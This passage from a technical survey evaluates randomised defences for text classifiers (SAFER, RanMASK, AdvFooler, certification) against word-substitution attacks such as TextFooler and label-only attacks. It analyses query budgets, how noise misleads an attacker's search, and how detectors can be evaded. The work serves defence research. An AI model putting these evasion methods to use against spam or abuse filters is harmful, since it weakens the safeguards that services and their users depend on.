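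The smaller gap at 90% masking is harder to interpret. With RoBERTa on AG News, voting beat averaging by 11 to 12 points under all three attacks, and the votes at that rate are far from unanimous. A vote count still gives the attacks a coarser signal than an average of scores does, and clean accuracy in these runs was also up to about 2 points higher with voting. Some of the remaining gap could be real protection against overconfident copies, but these experiments can't separate that protection from the effect of the coarser signal.

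### Voting in use, averaging in tests

Zeng and colleagues and Li and colleagues nevertheless expect voting to improve defences greatly in real applications. Moon and colleagues call it a practical defence because most attacks need the model's confidence values. This position is reasonable, since a company that runs a spam filter wants fewer spammers to get through, whether they fail because no suitable rewording exists or because they cannot find one. Voting requires no extra runs of the classifier once the copies have been classified, and it pushes attackers towards label-only attacks, which give them less information.

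The benefit of counting votes lasts only as long as attackers depend on the scores. Zeng and colleagues say that SAFER's robustness would drop significantly against an attack that changes more than one word at a time, since changing several words together can shift votes that changing any one of them would not. An attacker may also get the word ranking elsewhere. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) ran TextFooler against ensembles by finding the important words on the base classifier and assuming that the same words mattered to the ensemble. The aim was to save computation, but this approach also avoids a ranking in which every word scores zero.

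Zeng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both recommend averaging in evaluations, mainly because voting makes comparisons unfair. Most other defences return ordinary scores, which a greedy attack can use to choose its next change. The strongest defence in Li and colleagues' benchmark was FreeLB++, which trains the classifier on deliberately harmful changes to its word vectors and makes no random copies. Under TextFooler on AG News, FreeLB++ had 51.5% accuracy, while SAFER had 78.6% with voting and 31.8% with averaging.

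Switching from voting to averaging reverses the order of the randomised defences. In the benchmark, SAFER beats RanMASK at 90% masking by about 31 points with voting but trails it by 6 with averaging. Most of SAFER's lead under voting comes from the attack being unable to measure its own progress, so it would be misleading to conclude from the voting results alone that random synonyms protect news items much better than heavy masking.

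A drawback of testing with averaged scores is that the system under attack differs slightly from the one the defender would deploy or certify. Averaging is still better than counting votes for judging what the random copies contribute, as long as the attack was built to follow scores. Reporting both figures would be more informative than reporting either alone, since a large gap between them may mean that the attack failed because it lacked a signal to follow.

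## Why the attacker needs more queries

A greedy attack can use averaged scores to find which edits help, but it usually still makes more queries than it would against an undefended classifier. *LBA* argues that this matters in practice because queries cost money and a stream of similar texts may expose the attacker.

A randomised defence can raise the number of queries in three ways. The attacker may have to change more words, random variation in the classifier's answers may make the search less reliable, and more attacks may fail, which raises the count because failed attacks run for longer than successful ones. The counts published for each defence combine all three effects.

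Li and colleagues recorded the average number of queries per text in their benchmark, with score averaging for the randomised defences. These are their results for TextFooler. The "per success" columns divide this average by the success rate to give the number of queries an attacker makes per successful attack.

| System | AG News: queries | AG News: success rate | AG News: per success | IMDB: queries | IMDB: success rate | IMDB: per success |
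|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 317 | 79.6% | 399 | 488 | 88.8% | 550 |
| SAFER | 350 | 66.1% | 530 | 1,702 | 57.8% | 2,944 |
| RanMASK | 583 | 58.7% | 994 | 1,493 | 74.6% | 2,002 |
| FreeLB++ | 419 | 46.0% | 911 | 1,026 | 51.0% | 2,012 |

An attacker needs far more queries per text against RanMASK than against FreeLB++ on both datasets, even though FreeLB++ stops more attacks. The number of queries per successful attack is about the same for both defences.

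### Failed attacks and the query cap

A successful attack stops as soon as the label flips, while a failed one continues until it runs out of permitted edits or reaches the cap on queries. Any defence that makes more attacks fail will therefore raise the average query count, even if each successful attack uses the same number of queries as before. This part of the increase adds no information beyond accuracy under attack.

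The query count also depends on when the attacker gives up. If a defence stopped every attack, its query count would be the number of queries in a failed search. Under the benchmark's cap, the average for a 44-word news item cannot exceed 2,200 queries, whatever the defence. RanMASK's average of 583 would have been lower with a cap of 500, even though the defence would be the same.

The averages on AG News are well below 2,200 because TextFooler usually runs out of permitted edits first. An attack that revisited its earlier choices would use more queries and might succeed more often.

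### More words to change

An undefended classifier can change its label after a single substitution. Heavy masking prevents this for most texts, because each substitution appears in only a small share of the masked copies.

In the 43-word news item from the discussion of certificates, 90% of the words are masked in each copy. If the correct label has 90% of the votes, the attacker has to change the votes of more than 40% of the copies to remove its majority. With four words changed, at least one of them is visible in 33.4% of the copies, and with five the figure is 40.2%. The attacker therefore has to change at least five words, even if every copy that shows a changed word switches its vote.

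TextFooler uses 43 queries to rank the words and then up to 50 on each word it tries to change. One substitution therefore takes at most 93 queries, and five take at most 293. The strict minimum of five words applies only to voting, but averaging also reduces the effect of each edit, because most copies do not contain it.

The extra queries partly reflect real robustness, because the smoothed classifier tolerates more changes before its label flips. The size of this effect is unclear because the benchmark does not report how many words each attack changed.

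### Answers that vary between queries

A randomised system draws new randomised copies of the text for every query, so the same text gets a slightly different score each time. TextFooler treats these differences as effects of its edits. An unimportant word can therefore come out near the top of its ranking of important words, and the attack may use dozens of queries and one of its permitted edits on that word.

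Comparing defences with similar success rates helps separate this effect from the effect of failures. The table pairs each randomised defence in the benchmark with the closest one that does not combine random copies. All figures are for TextFooler. DNE trains the classifier on blends of each word's vector with its synonyms' vectors, and combines several random answers. The defences on the right change only the training.

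| Dataset | Randomised defence | Success rate | Queries | Closest non-random defence | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | SAFER | 66.1% | 350 | InfoBERT | 66.5% | 370 |
| AG News | DNE | 69.8% | 368 | ASCC | 69.6% | 327 |
| AG News | RanMASK | 58.7% | 583 | Training on attacked texts | 58.9% | 405 |
| IMDB | SAFER | 57.8% | 1,702 | FreeLB++ | 51.0% | 1,026 |
| IMDB | DNE | 68.2% | 1,223 | FreeLB | 68.3% | 605 |
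| IMDB | RanMASK | 74.6% | 1,493 | PGD-K | 72.3% | 578 |

On AG News, attacking SAFER or DNE takes about as many queries as attacking the defence each is paired with, so failed attacks explain most of the increase over plain BERT. RanMASK takes 44% more queries than its paired defence. On IMDB, all three randomised defences take far more queries than the defences they are paired with.

Noise would explain this pattern. Li and colleagues averaged 100 copies per query on AG News but only 16 on IMDB, so the answers on IMDB varied more. RanMASK is the exception on AG News because it hides 90% of the words, and copies that share so few words get very different scores. The comparison doesn't rule out that the randomised defences also force the attacker to change more words, especially in long reviews.

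### What noise costs the attacker

Suppose the correct label's score has standard deviation σ across random copies. The system averages n copies per query, so the score it returns has variance σ²/n. If the attacker submits the same text r times and averages the scores, the variance falls to σ²/(nr).

The attacker wants to know which of two candidate words lowers the score more. The difference between their two averages has a variance of 2σ²/(nr), since both are noisy. To detect a true difference of δ at about two standard errors, the attacker needs

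δ ≥ 2 · √(2σ²/(nr)), which gives r ≥ 8σ²/(nδ²)

If each copy counts as either right or wrong and 90% of them are right, the standard deviation σ is 0.3. With δ = 0.05, the attacker must then submit each candidate 288 times to a system that classifies one copy per query. If the system classifies 100 copies per query, three submissions are enough.

| Copies per query (n) | Repeats of each candidate | Queries to test 50 candidates | Chance that one query each puts the better candidate ahead |
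|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 14,400 | 55% |
| 16 | 18 | 900 | 68% |
| 100 | 3 | 150 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores and applies to TextFooler, which doesn't repeat its queries. At n = 1, TextFooler orders a pair correctly little more often than chance. At n = 100 it usually orders a pair correctly, but it has to pick the lowest score from as many as 50 candidates. Even if none of the 50 had any effect, the lowest score would be about 0.07 below the true value on average, which is more than the real difference of 0.05 in the example. If the attack also uses this score as the baseline for the next word, a useful edit to that word may look like no improvement.

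The product nr is about 288 whatever n is. The system has to classify about 288 copies of each of the two candidates before the attacker can tell them apart, and n only determines how many queries that takes. If the defender uses more copies per query, the system does more computation for each query and the attacker needs fewer queries.

Using more copies makes the answers steadier, which helps ordinary users but also gives the attacker a clear signal. As n grows, the protection that noise provides disappears, leaving only the robustness of the smoothed classifier. The calculation doesn't apply to votes that stay at 100–0, which contain neither noise nor signal.

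### AdvFooler: noise without copies

A defender who only wants to mislead the attacker's search could keep n at 1 and make the noise small enough that users don't notice it. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a defence called AdvFooler, which runs an existing classifier once per query, without retraining, and adds a little normally distributed noise to the values passed between layers. This increases the running time by less than 3%. The defender raises the noise level until clean accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount, which is one percentage point in the paper.

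They work out what the noise does to the importance scores by which TextFooler and BERT-Attack rank words. If the noise in a layer has variance ν and is small, the measured importance is normally distributed around the true importance, with variance

ν · (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

where a and b describe how sensitive the score is to that layer for the original text and for the text without the word in question. (The paper prints the two lengths without the squares, but its own derivation leads to the squares.) In one news item, "Airlines" was the most important word before they added the noise and "Yesterday" came out on top afterwards.

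The noise doesn't shift the average, so an attacker who averages repeated answers can still recover the true ranking. In the calculation above, AdvFooler corresponds to a small σ and n = 1.

Hoang and colleagues followed the benchmark's rules for the attacker. These are their results for TextFooler, with BERT as the base classifier.

| System | AG News: accuracy under attack | AG News: queries | IMDB: accuracy under attack | IMDB: queries |
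|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 36.8% | 317 | 11.9% | 439 |
| FreeLB | 49.9% | 357 | 28.9% | 670 |
| SAFER | 46.7% | 333 | 50.5% | 1,262 |
| RanMASK | 54.6% | 512 | 35.8% | 2,392 |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 701 | 49.1% | 2,759 |

Comparing AdvFooler with FreeLB on AG News isolates the effect of noise fairly well. The two systems have almost the same accuracy under attack, but the attacker needs about twice as many queries against AdvFooler. AdvFooler's clean accuracy on AG News was 93.7%, compared with 95.1% for plain BERT, a loss slightly larger than the intended one point. On IMDB it lost only 0.2 points. The accuracies under attack aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who measured 19.1% for undefended BERT on AG News under nominally the same rules.

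AdvFooler also combines well with training-based defences. Adding it to a classifier trained with FreeLB raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB.

Some of AdvFooler's benefit comes from undoing finished attacks rather than misleading the attacker's search. Hoang and colleagues used HotFlip, a white-box attack, on BERT without noise, then ran the resulting texts through the noisy version and took the most common of five answers. Accuracy on AG News was 48.3%, compared with 37.7% without noise. Random rewording undid some attacks in a similar way in the fragility test by Wang, Bao and colleagues.

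The increase in queries depends on the attack. MAYA, which replaces words and paraphrases phrases and whole sentences, made 173 queries per text against plain BERT and 199 against AdvFooler. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to 21.0%, so most of these attacks still succeeded.

Too much noise helps the attacker. Most attacks stop at the first wrong label, and each query is another chance to get one. If each query had a 1% chance of returning a wrong label at random, an attack of 317 queries would have a 96% chance of getting at least one. Hoang and colleagues tried RanMASK's masking on plain BERT with one masked copy per query, and accuracy on AG News was 0% under all three attacks. This BERT had not been trained on masked text, which must explain part of the result.

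The noise leaves the classifier's confidence scores about as useful to honest users as before. Hoang and colleagues note that a system could also deny the attacker useful scores by returning the same confidence for every text, so they measured how far the classifier's confidence differs from its actual accuracy. On AG News the average gap was 2.3% with the noise and 3.9% without it, and on IMDB it was 6.9% with the noise and 6.3% without it.

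Another test of AdvFooler used a label-only attack, which starts with a heavily altered text, gradually restores the original, and keeps the last version that the system still mislabels. Near the boundary between two labels, AdvFooler sometimes returns the wrong label by chance. The attack then restores too much of the original text and ends with a version that usually gets the right label.

Accuracy under this attack was 58.3% for plain BERT and between 78.8% and 85.7% for AdvFooler, rising with the noise level. Hoang and colleagues again scored each text by the most common of five answers, which is the right way to judge a text that the attacker will submit later. But the attack acted on each answer without repeating the query, so the result mainly shows that an attack designed for fixed labels does badly when the labels vary. Repeating each query to check the answer would have multiplied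 the number of queries.

### Label-only attacks with small budgets

Recent label-only attacks can succeed with fewer queries than TextFooler makes, if the attacker accepts a more heavily altered text. Researchers once expected label-only attacks to need very many queries.

*HQA-Attack* (2024) allowed 1,000 queries per text, a common limit at the time. It reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 2.8% while changing 11% of the words. On Google's and Alibaba's commercial text services, it used 350 queries because the providers limited the number of calls.

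*LBA*, from July 2026, measures how many queries TextFooler makes on each dataset and bases its query budgets on that number. The smallest budgets are about half that number or less. The table shows the results at these smallest budgets, with BERT as the target. MR contains sentences from film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses.

| Dataset | TextFooler's average queries | Smallest budget | Success rate | Words changed by *LBA* | Words changed by the next-best label-only attack |
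|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 110 | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| AG News | 255 | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp | 406 | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB | 733 | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

All the label-only attacks in this comparison have the same success rate because they start from the same randomly altered text. They use their remaining queries to make the text resemble the original again, so an attacker with few queries ends up with a text that is less like the original. *LBA* improves on the other attacks by preserving more of the original. With a limit of 100 queries on AG News, TextFooler succeeded on only 16.1% of the texts, but it changed only 6.3% of the words in those.

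The quality of the altered texts is a limitation. *LBA* used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to assess its altered AG News items. GPT-4o gave 87.4% of them the original label but rated only 15.5% as fully understandable. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.85, barely above the 0.84 minimum in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, so many of them probably fell below that minimum and would not have counted as successes there.

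An attacker achieves much less with 100 queries when the limits on changes to the text are stricter. PivotAttack, published by Liang and colleagues in March 2026, succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of the MR sentences, compared with 41.3% for the next-best attack. On Yelp it succeeded on only 9.7%, level with the best earlier attack, but changed 1% of the words. *LBA* reached 97.1% on Yelp, but it was allowed twice as many queries and changed eight times the share of words.

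Attack success against larger language models also depends on the query budget. Against Qwen2.5 trained for the task, PivotAttack succeeded on 3.9% of Yelp reviews at 100 queries. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reached 64.2% at 1,000 queries, running three attacks in sequence and changing at most a tenth of the words. On Yahoo questions, which the model sorts into ten topics, the rates were 46.2% for PivotAttack and 56.5% for Chen and colleagues. PivotAttack's highest success rate was 93.5%, on Yahoo questions against Qwen2.5 without task-specific training, but that model had labelled only 23.7% of the questions correctly before the attack.

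A defence that multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs can still help, especially for long texts that the attacker wants to leave nearly unchanged. But nobody seems to have measured how these newer attacks perform against random copies. PivotAttack, LBA and the sequence of attacks by Chen and colleagues were all tested on classifiers without a randomised defence.

*HQA-Attack* reports the closest test, on a BERT classifier defended by DNE. Accuracy under attack on AG News stayed between 16% and 19%, compared with 2.8% for plain BERT. The attack changed 9.8% of words, about the same as for plain BERT. But the paper treats DNE as a training method, so the test may have left out DNE's random ensemble.

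In principle, random copies should disturb label-only attacks most near the boundary between two labels, where these attacks do much of their searching. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier assigns the wrong one to 55% of all possible copies of a text. A system that classifies one copy returns the wrong label 55% of the time. A vote over 100 copies returns it about 84% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 copies 99.9% of the time. Here too, using more copies gives the attacker more reliable answers.

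Some attackers don't rely on queries to the target. *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that query-based attacks still need too many queries for real applications, and instead uses texts that transfer from one model to another. *Q-FAKER* (2025) prepares a text without querying its target, then gets a single attempt with it. Noisy scores can't mislead an attacker who doesn't use them, so a randomised defence stops such a text only if the base classifier labels most of the text's randomised copies correctly.

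## What the defence costs in accuracy and computation

A randomised defence alters every text it receives, so the base classifier has to label even unattacked news items and reviews from damaged copies. It labels many such copies for each answer. The masking rate largely determines how much accuracy the defender loses on unattacked texts, and the number of copies determines how much computation each answer takes.

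### Accuracy and certified words at each masking rate

Zeng and colleagues trained a separate RoBERTa classifier for each masking rate and tested it on 1,000 texts per dataset. The table shows their published clean accuracy and median number of certified words. The "limit" columns, calculated for this reference, give the most changed words a valid certificate could cover in a text of average length (43 words for AG News, 20 for SST-2), even if all copies agreed on the label.

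| Masking rate | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: certified words | AG News: limit | SST-2: clean accuracy | SST-2: certified words | SST-2: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | – | – | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 | 91.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 | 89.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |
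| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 | 49.6% | none | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 12 | – | – | – |

The published numbers of certified words rely on the β shortcut and are probably one too high. On AG News, they exceed the limit by one at every masking rate from 40% to 80%. The votes in that range were evidently one-sided enough that only the masking rate limited the number of certified words.

Above 80% masking, the limit rises quickly, but the number of certified words doesn't rise as fast. A copy of a 43-word item shows four words at 90% masking and two at 95%, so predictions on the copies agree less often. Going from 80% to 90% adds two certified words and lowers accuracy by about one point, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 texts. Going from 90% to 95% lowers accuracy by 5.3 points and adds no certified words.

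The trade-off is worse on SST-2, where no text can get a valid certificate for even one changed word at masking rates up to 50%. Certifying half of the texts against one changed word requires masking about 70% of the words, which makes clean accuracy 9 points lower than at 30%. Zeng and colleagues used 30% masking in their attack tests because its clean accuracy was higher, so the SST-2 system they attacked had no valid certificates.

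### Why topics survive masking and opinions do not

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how many words in a text indicate its label. A sports story mentions teams, players, scores and leagues, and almost any of these is enough to identify the topic, whereas a short review may have only one or two opinion words.

If ten of the 43 words in a news item indicate its topic, a randomly masked copy that keeps four words includes at least one of them 67% of the time. If a 20-word review has a single opinion word, a copy that keeps two words includes it only 10% of the time. Voting may not make up for this, because a classifier given no opinion word may well choose the same label each time. If that label is "negative", a positive review loses the vote by a wide margin.

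At 90% masking on SST-2, Zeng and colleagues could not train a working classifier. Accuracy was 49.6% on this two-label task, no better than giving every text the same label. Part of the failure may come from the training rather than a lack of information, since CERT-ED still classified most IMDB reviews correctly at a rate where RanMASK did no better than guessing.

Classifiers lose accuracy on tasks that compare two sentences even at low masking rates. Zeng and colleagues also tested RanMASK on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Masking only 15% of the words and taking a majority vote lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points on average, from 91.0%. The defence also gave little protection, with 5.8% accuracy under BERT-Attack. A contradiction can depend on a single word, so hiding that word would explain the loss in clean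 accuracy.

### The apparent gain on film reviews

On IMDB reviews, RanMASK at 30% masking raised clean accuracy from 91.5% for undefended RoBERTa to between 92.5% and 93.5%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier relies too much on words that have little to do with the verdict, which are common in long reviews. Random masking would make those words less dependable during training, so the classifier would learn to use better evidence.

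The explanation is plausible, but the gain is doubtful. The IMDB figures appear to come from 200 reviews, so 1.5 points would be three reviews. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set, with BERT as the base classifier, and found 92.3% with RanMASK and 92.1% without. It is safer to conclude that moderate masking doesn't reduce accuracy on long reviews. It also doesn't provide a certificate, since a changed word is visible in 70% of the copies. CERT-ED reports 86.9% accuracy for RanMASK on IMDB at 90% masking, where certificates become possible.

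### Adversarial training needs one run per answer

FreeLB++, the strongest defence in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, needs extra computation during training rather than during use. For each batch of training texts, it searches in small steps for a harmful change to the word vectors, taking 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The original FreeLB kept this change within a small distance, and removing that limit raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% in one comparison by Li and colleagues.

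Each step of the search requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training on AG News takes perhaps 30 times as much computation. But this training happens only once. Afterwards, each answer takes one run of the classifier, compared with 100 for RanMASK and SAFER on AG News and 16 on IMDB.

| Dataset | System | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
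|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT, undefended | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News | SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB | BERT, undefended | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB | SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
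| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ has higher clean accuracy than RanMASK on both datasets and beats it in five of the six attack tests. The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where RanMASK leads by 7.7 points and has the best result of any defence in the benchmark. BERT-Attack's substitutes need not be close in meaning to the original words, so they may lie outside the region that FreeLB++ covered in training, whereas a mask hides any word equally well.

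The comparison is not quite neutral, because Li and colleagues designed FreeLB++ themselves and using 16 copies per answer may have handicapped the randomised defences on IMDB. But the number of copies is unlikely to explain margins of more than 20 points under two attacks. Adversarial training looks like the better choice for a defender concerned only with today's attacks, though it provides no certificate. Zeng and colleagues suggest combining RanMASK with FreeLB, since RanMASK alters the input and FreeLB alters the training, but they leave testing this to future work.

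### How many runs an answer takes

Zeng and colleagues ran RoBERTa on 6,000 masked copies of each text they certified, using 1,000 to predict the label and 5,000 for the certificate. For 1,000 texts, that is up to 6 million runs at each masking rate. They used only 100 copies per query in their attack tests to save time.

Later work hasn't lowered these numbers much. For AdaptDel, published in November 2025, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for prediction and 4,000 for a certificate, again with RoBERTa. Their IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so testing one system on it takes about 125 million runs.

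Attacks multiply the computation required, because the defender must classify every copy in every query. The table combines the average number of TextFooler queries in the benchmark with the number of copies per query.

| System | AG News: queries per text | AG News: classifier runs | IMDB: queries per text | IMDB: classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 317 | 317 | 488 | 488 |
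| FreeLB++ | 419 | 419 | 1,026 | 1,026 |
| SAFER | 350 | 35,010 | 1,702 | 27,227 |
| RanMASK | 583 | 58,340 | 1,493 | 23,894 |

On AG News, the defender runs the classifier 184 times as often with RanMASK as without a defence, while the attacker sends less than twice as many queries. With 1,000 copies per query, attacking a single news item would take more than half a million runs. A defence that makes attackers send more queries therefore also burdens the defender, unless the service charges for queries or limits them.

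The delay a user notices grows more slowly than the number of runs. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) timed several defences on film-review sentences of about 20 words, using one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. Plain BERT took 15.7 milliseconds per sentence and SAFER took 27.6, only 76% longer. This is presumably because the card can process many short copies at once, and a single sentence leaves most of it idle. A busy server has no idle capacity, so processing time there should grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

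RanMASK also uses most of its computation on mask symbols. At 90% masking, a copy of a 43-word text contains 39 mask symbols and four words, but the network still processes all 43 positions. CERT-ED avoids this by deleting words instead of masking them.

### How many copies a certificate needs

Certificates for images use even larger samples. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 photographs with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 copies per certificate, which it describes as infeasible for larger classifiers.

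Text can be certified with far fewer copies, because the certified radius is a small whole number and a more precise estimate often doesn't change it. For the 43-word item at 90% masking, with β = 1 and 95% confidence, if 100 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on the true vote share is 97.0%. This certifies six changed words, the most that any sample could certify. If 90 of the 100 copies agree, four changed words are certified, and the result is the same if 4,500 of 5,000 agree.

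A larger sample still makes the result less dependent on chance. A text with a true vote share of 90% might get only 85 votes out of 100, which would reduce its certificate by one word. A defender could start with a small sample and draw more copies only if the bound falls just short of certifying one more word, but the confidence calculation would have to account for the repeated looks at the data.

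*RRISE* tries to avoid most of the sampling by training a second network to predict the vote shares directly. A one-time calibration on known examples then turns the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. This kind of calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble those examples, but an attacker has an incentive to send inputs that don't.

### Close votes are unstable

For some texts the votes split almost evenly, and a small sample of votes often gives the wrong majority. The table shows how often this happens with two labels, leaving out ties.

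| True share of the majority label | 16 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 34% | 31% | 10% |
| 55% | 26% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 14% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |

At a true share of 52%, 100 copies also produce a tie about 7% of the time. Keeping the error to 5% takes about 1,700 copies at 52% and about 6,800 at 51%, because halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of copies needed.

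An honest user may therefore submit the same borderline text twice and get two different answers, which is awkward for a service that has to justify its decisions, such as a filter for abusive comments. The defender could derive the masks from the text itself, so that the same text always gets the same masked copies and the same answer. That answer would be no more likely to match the majority vote over all possible masks.

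Another remedy is to decline to answer when the vote is too close, as Levine and Feizi's system does. The certification procedure in *CluCERT* applies a statistical test to the top label's lead. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the winner of a two-way vote needs at least 61 votes out of 100, or 532 out of 1,000. A person or another system then has to decide the cases left unanswered. Heavy masking makes votes closer, so a defender who raises the masking rate to get larger certificates may also need more copies to get a steady answer.

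### Large language models as base classifiers

The computation required grows with the size of the base classifier. For each dataset, *CluCERT* used 1,000 altered copies of each of 2,000 texts, or 2 million copies in all. If a news item and its instructions total 100 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), classifying 1,000 copies to label that one item takes 100,000 tokens.

Vicuna, like Alpaca, classified text more accurately when it filled in the masked words first. In the *CluCERT* tests, this raised its clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.4% on SST-2 and from 82.3% to 84.1% on AG News. Filling in the words takes another model call for each masked copy, so the gain requires more computation. *CluCERT* got a similar gain from dictionary synonyms without the extra calls.

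*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a separate model to clean up each altered copy before it is given to the base model, so the base model needs no training on altered text. This suits a defender who cannot retrain a commercial model, but every copy has to pass through two models.

Published figures on computation for large language models mostly compare one method with another. Even the faster methods may need too much computation for a service that has to filter every message.

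### Training on altered text

Many randomised defences train the base classifier on altered inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that, for images, this training requires more computation and lowers clean accuracy.

Training a text classifier on altered texts can recover accuracy otherwise lost to randomisation. Wang and colleagues randomly altered each SST-2 text once and classified the result, so each prediction required one run of BERT. They then added altered texts to the training data and repeated the test.

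| Random alteration | Clean accuracy: ordinary training | Clean accuracy: altered texts added | Under TextFooler: ordinary training | Under TextFooler: altered texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | – | 36.2% | – |
| Synonyms for a quarter of the words | 90.5% | 91.8% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| Inserted adverbs | 89.5% | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| One element replaced by a language model | 86.2% | 88.0% | 67.6% | 68.5% |

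With random synonyms, the extra training recovered 1.3 of the 2.1 lost accuracy points and also improved accuracy under attack. With inserted adverbs, it recovered 2.0 of the 3.1 lost points but lowered accuracy by 18.5 points under TextFooler and 22.5 points under BERT-Attack.

Noise in the scores would explain the loss of protection after training. A classifier that has learned to ignore added adverbs gives nearly the same score whichever adverbs the system inserts, so the attacker can again see how each edit affects the score. If this explanation is right, much of the protection from inserted adverbs had come from erratic scores, and training removed it along with the errors on texts that had not been attacked.

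### Randomising only suspicious texts

Most texts that a service receives are not adversarial, so the defender can preserve accuracy and save computation by altering only suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues first screen each text with their detector of unnatural texts, a BERT model trained on ordinary texts and the output of four attacks. If the detector flags a text, the system replaces a quarter of the words with random synonyms before classifying it. Other texts go to the classifier unchanged.

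The table compares this system with plain BERT. MR consists of film-review sentences, and MNLI is a sentence-pair task like SNLI. The last column is an estimate made for this reference, based on the success rates Wang and colleagues measured when TextFooler attacked plain BERT and also had to get past the detector.

| Dataset | Clean: plain BERT | Clean: with detector | Under TextFooler: plain BERT | Under TextFooler: with detector | Plain BERT, if TextFooler must evade the detector |
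|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.2% | 86.4% | 16.9% | 66.2% | 52% |
| SST-2 | 92.6% | 92.4% | 36.2% | 72.3% | 59% |
| IMDB | 92.4% | 92.3% | 12.4% | 89.2% | 54% |
| MNLI | 84.0% | 82.7% | 11.3% | 68.1% | 46% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes on the three review datasets. On SST-2, SAFER had 90.8% clean accuracy in the same comparison, 1.6 points less than the system with the detector. Its accuracy under TextFooler was slightly higher than that system's, at 75.1%.

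The last column matters because a text that gets past the detector receives no randomisation. An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for such texts, and the system is then no more robust than its underlying classifier. If that classifier is about as vulnerable as plain BERT, accuracy on IMDB would be nearer 54% than 89%. The detector still helps a great deal, since plain BERT's accuracy is only 12.4% when the attacker can write unnatural texts.

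The detector also makes its own mistakes. In the TextFooler test on SST-2, it caught 89.6% of the attacked texts and wrongly flagged about 9% of the ordinary ones. On IMDB, it missed 29% of the texts from an attack that was not in its training data.

Bao and colleagues measured how a detector affects accuracy in ADFAR, an earlier version of this system. ADFAR's detector and classifier share one BERT model, and its random synonyms favour common words, which BERT handles more reliably than rare ones. On SST-2, randomising every text gave 90.6% clean accuracy and 82.6% accuracy under TextFooler. Randomising only the texts the detector flagged gave 92.3% and 73.8%. The detector therefore raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 8.8 points, presumably because it missed some attacked texts, which were then not randomised.

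ADFAR took 18.1 milliseconds per sentence in the timing test, 15% longer than plain BERT. It processes most texts once and flagged texts twice.

Zeng and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for defences such as RanMASK, with an ordinary classifier for texts that appear unaltered and a defended one for the rest. If a separate detector flagged 9% of unaltered texts and RanMASK classified 100 copies of each, the average unaltered text would take about 11 runs instead of 100. The saving would mostly disappear under attack, because the detector would flag most of the attacker's queries. RanMASK's certificate would also no longer hold, since its proof does not cover an altered text that the detector sends to the ordinary classifier.

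## Attacks designed for a randomised classifier

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger work as if every classifier gave the same text the same scores each time. An attacker who knows about the random copies can design an attack that accounts for them, and defenders have to expect this because anyone can read the papers on these defences. The proper test is therefore an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

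### How adaptive attacks broke the image defences of 2018

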